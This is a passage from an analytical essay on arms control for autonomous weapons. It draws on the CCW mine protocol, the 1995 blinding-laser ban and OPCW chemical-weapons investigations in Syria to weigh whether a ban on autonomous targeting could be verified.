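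Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size or payload. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, however they were controlled. Cold War treaties did this by restricting whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but it would also prohibit the remotely operated drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on.

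### One mine in a thousand

The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines regulates weapons that, like autonomous weapons, are left to act on their own. It defines a mine as a munition designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. The ICRC uses the same words in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The treaty text in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it harmless, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The same limits apply to mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas.

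If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, but only 10 may still work after 120. If none of the 1,000 destroys itself in the meantime, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, so it can fail no more than 1 per cent of the time.

A deminer could therefore find a working mine after 120 days even if the army had complied with the protocol. If the army had laid 5,000 mines that just met the limit, about five would still work on average, and the chance of eight or more would be about 13 per cent. The chance of 20 or more would be below one in a million, so finding that many would be strong evidence that the mines did not meet the limit. A state might still blame a faulty batch, since the limits apply to how the mines are "designed and constructed".

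The deminer needs the number of mines laid to make this calculation. For scattered mines, the protocol requires armies to record that number, the date and the self-destruction time. However, a party can withhold minefield information from its enemy for security reasons while either side's forces are on the other's territory.

Another of the protocol's rules is far easier to check. Anti-personnel mines must produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that from eight grammes of iron, which a technician can test on a single mine. A rule that every autonomous drone must contain a self-destruct fuse would be similarly easy to check. A maximum rate of attacks on wrong targets would be hard to check, like the one-in-a-thousand limit, because outsiders would need the attacker's records to know how many attacks there had been.

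The protocol does not provide for inspections. Its parties must hold a conference every year and submit reports, which may cover their steps to meet the technical requirements. They must prevent and suppress violations, train their forces, and punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. They also promise to consult each other about problems. States could delay applying the self-destruction rules to older mines for up to nine years. Belarus invoked this provision in a 2004 declaration, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

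These provisions are weak, but they give governments a regular occasion to question each other. The annual conferences were still taking place almost three decades later, with the twenty-seventh scheduled for November 2025, according to UNODA. A protocol on autonomous weapons could copy the arrangement and ask only for what many CCW parties have already accepted.

### Why states banned blinding lasers without inspections

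In October 1995 the parties to the CCW banned the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if the weapons also have other functions. The ban entered into force in 1998, and an undated treaty list on vLex shows 109 parties.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an ICRC lawyer's account of the negotiations. At an expert meeting in January 1995, only the United States delegation opposed having any protocol. The United States was about to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes. According to Doswald-Beck, the two weapons convinced indifferent governments that such lasers were no longer science fiction and would spread quickly.

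Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. It then ended the rifle laser programme.

Armies also gave up little under the ban. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide weapons, and the protocol does not prohibit blindness that these cause incidentally. Scharre and Lamberth add that armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which has much of the same effect on the battlefield.

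Negotiators raised verification mainly as a reason to leave provisions out. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman also thought that a production ban would need intrusive checks. Austria had proposed an article committing states to consult each other about compliance, but Doswald-Beck writes that it was dropped for lack of time. If the supporters had insisted on inspections, there might have been no protocol.

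Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the ban on blinding lasers had worked "remarkably well to date". Without inspections, that judgement has to rest largely on the absence of known violations. Inter Press Service mentioned unsubstantiated reports, from before the ban, of laser weapons in the Iran-Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia.

The absence of known violations is fairly good evidence of compliance with the ban on blinding lasers. These lasers permanently destroy parts of the retina, so a doctor can examine the damage long afterwards. A rangefinder might have blinded one soldier, but an army could hardly explain hundreds of blinded soldiers after a single battle. Autonomous attacks leave no distinctive injury, and a burnt lorry looks the same whether a person or a machine chose it as the target. Ten years without a proven autonomous attack would therefore be much weaker evidence of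 compliance than ten years without large numbers of blinded soldiers.

### What investigators established in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. States must declare their chemical weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can also investigate alleged attacks.

Even these checks failed to find all of Syria's chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the OPCW had been unable to confirm the declaration that Bashar al-Assad's government submitted in 2014. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, which killed an estimated 1,400 people. Assad's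 government had hidden these rockets from inspectors for a decade, and a government could also hide a software setting.

The investigations of attacks achieved more. In its first report to assign blame, published in April 2020, an OPCW team examined three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that at about six in the morning on 30 March, an Su-22 of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade took off from Shayrat airbase and dropped an M4000 bomb containing sarin, which affected at least 60 people (quoted on the website Al-Bab, 2020).

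The team identified the brigade, the airbase and the type of bomb without Syria's help. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) describes the new authorities' assistance as the first Syrian cooperation with any of the team's investigations. The team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds" to believe something, is lower than a criminal court's. Assad's government rejected the team's findings and called a later one "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

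The fifth report, on a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, shows how long chemical evidence can last. The OPCW had stored the gas cylinder since April 2017, so the team could still order new tests when it began work on the case in 2024. Specialists measured chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, looked for a marker that reactive chlorine leaves in paint, and studied the loss of zinc from the brass valve. The team also used the chemical data to assess whether someone had staged the scene.

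In Syria, laboratory samples could help to show that someone had used a banned weapon, because chlorine leaves physical traces such as corroded brass, whatever the intent of the person who released it. Investigators then had to find out who had used it. After a drone attack, investigators may quickly learn from the wreckage whose weapon it was. It is harder to establish whether the attack broke the rule on human control, because the decision to attack leaves no trace on the target, and the explosive leaves the same residue whether a pilot or a program chose it.

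The OPCW team also had to infer who had ordered the attacks. Its coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that attacks "of such a strategic nature" would only have happened on orders from the military command, according to The Times of Israel. This is plausible for sarin bombs, which an air force controls closely. Investigators might similarly argue that nobody installs search software on thousands of drones without senior approval. But this would not show whether the software or an operator chose a particular lorry.

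An investigation also needs an institution to support it. The OPCW's members created the team in 2018 after Russia vetoed an earlier joint mission with the UN, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The CCW has no comparable organisation, and because it decides by consensus, a single government could block one.

### Does a treaty need verification?

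In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory panel, judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical means of verification. Altmann quoted this judgement in 2024 and replied that an international body holding the codes of sealed attack records could check attacks afterwards. But he too considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify little today, which is also consistent with much of the commission's judgement.

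Scharre and Lamberth question whether formal verification is always necessary. They point to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas. Neither had a verification system, but both restrained most states. On their account, states need some way of observing each other, and in war they hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Germany gave up a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War without a treaty, after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it.

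A rule can also restrain an army from within. Commanders train soldiers to follow it, lawyers can cite it, and a soldier who sees a violation knows that it is one. Insiders talked about Lavender even though they risked prosecution. Violations are most likely to be exposed when they are routine. If an army used search software along a whole front, thousands of operators would know and the enemy would capture some of them, but a single unit that used it for one night might keep it secret.

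Scharre and Lamberth find, however, that complete bans on a weapon have mostly lasted better than rules allowing it in some circumstances and not others. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed during the world wars. The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons contains both kinds of rule, and its limits on area, duration and type of target resemble the ones that failed. Fear of reprisal also does not protect victims who cannot retaliate, as in Syria.

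The case for verification starts from the advantage a state could gain by cheating. Altmann argues that a state that secretly kept banned weapons could defeat a more honest one, and that fear of this would lead even honest states to hide weapons. As an invented example, suppose jamming stops 70 per cent of drones that need a pilot throughout the flight, but only 20 per cent of those that search for their own targets. If a state launched 1,000 of each, 300 piloted drones would get through, compared with 800 autonomous ones. A state that expected anything like this difference would hesitate to rely on its enemy's word.

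Negotiators could reduce the temptation to cheat by allowing tracking software. If 600 of 1,000 tracking drones got through, a cheat who switched to search would get only 200 more through, instead of the 500 more it would gain if tracking were banned. The ban on blinding lasers similarly left armies dazzling lasers as a substitute. But allowing tracking would make a ban harder to check as well as easier to accept, because tracking and search are the two settings that outsiders find hardest to tell apart.

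The timing has also become less favourable for a ban. According to Doswald-Beck, blinding lasers were the first weapon since 1868 that states banned before anyone had used it in battle. Altmann thought in 2024 that a preventive ban on autonomous weapons was still possible because armies did not yet depend on them, but he warned that this might change within a few years. Russia and Ukraine now appear to have such weapons and would have to give them up under a ban.

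Some governments that complain about verification would not sign even if the checks were better. Altmann notes that states have sometimes used the problem as a pretext. Verification was a major issue in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. The government then commissioned studies of the technical questions, which appeared in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

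The laser ban is an encouraging precedent for rules that armies can follow without giving up much and whose violations people would notice. A ban on searching for vehicles in heavily jammed areas has neither advantage, so by Nitze's standard the demand for verification is hard to dismiss in that case.

Relying on reprisals instead could make a ban collapse over a violation that never happened. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 gas ban would stop binding them if another country broke it. An army usually knows when an enemy has used gas. But an army that applied the same policy to autonomous weapons might see a drone turn towards a lorry, detect no radio signal from it, conclude that the enemy had broken the ban, and let its own drones search for targets autonomously. It could do this even if a pilot was steering the enemy drone through an optical fibre.
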